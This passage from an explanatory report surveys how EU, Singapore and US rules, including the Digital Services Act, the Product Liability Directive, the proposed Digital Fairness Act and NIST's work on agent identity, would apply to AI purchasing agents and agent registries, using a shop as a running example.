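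The **Digital Services Act** fits better because it doesn't require the buyer to be a consumer. It covers services that store and publish information for their users, which probably includes a company that runs a public registry of agents. Such a platform must explain the main factors that determine the order of its results. If it removes or demotes a listing for breaking its rules, it must give reasons. The agent's provider can then complain free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint.

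Companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from the duties on ranking and complaints, but they must still give reasons. Many agent registries could be that small. The law probably doesn't cover a scorer that only analyzes public blockchain data, since such a scorer doesn't store listings for providers. Courts would also have to decide whether a fall in a calculated score counts as a demotion.

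The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so someone injured by a defective agent could claim compensation without proving negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, which gives operators another reason to keep good records. A consumer marketplace that appears to be the seller may be liable if it can't name a responsible supplier within a month.

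The shop could not claim under the directive because only individuals can. Its customers could not claim for the leak alone either, since the directive does not provide compensation for a breach of privacy, so they would have to rely on data protection law. They might have a claim under the directive if a defective agent destroyed their personal photos.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which already bans fake consumer reviews and undisclosed paid rankings. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), the Act would also give people clear rights when an AI agent buys for them. It covers sales to consumers, so it wouldn't help the shop. It would apply 12 months after taking effect, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains,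 and Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes parts of the proposal but argues that it still leaves users to do too much to protect themselves.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI recommends restricting an agent's tools and data, requiring human approval at important points, and giving agents identities traceable to a responsible person or organisation. It is meant for organisations that deploy agents, such as the shop and the assistant's operator, and creates no right of appeal for a delisted provider.

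In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has asked for views on how to identify AI agents, control their access and link their actions to a person's authorization. Its concept paper focuses on agents inside organisations, where an employer can issue every identity. That would help the shop keep track of its own assistant, but not of B and D, which belong to strangers. A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would require certain platforms to admit agents that a consumer has authorized "on the same terms as a user", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill could give an assistant access to more sellers without making it easier to find out who runs them.
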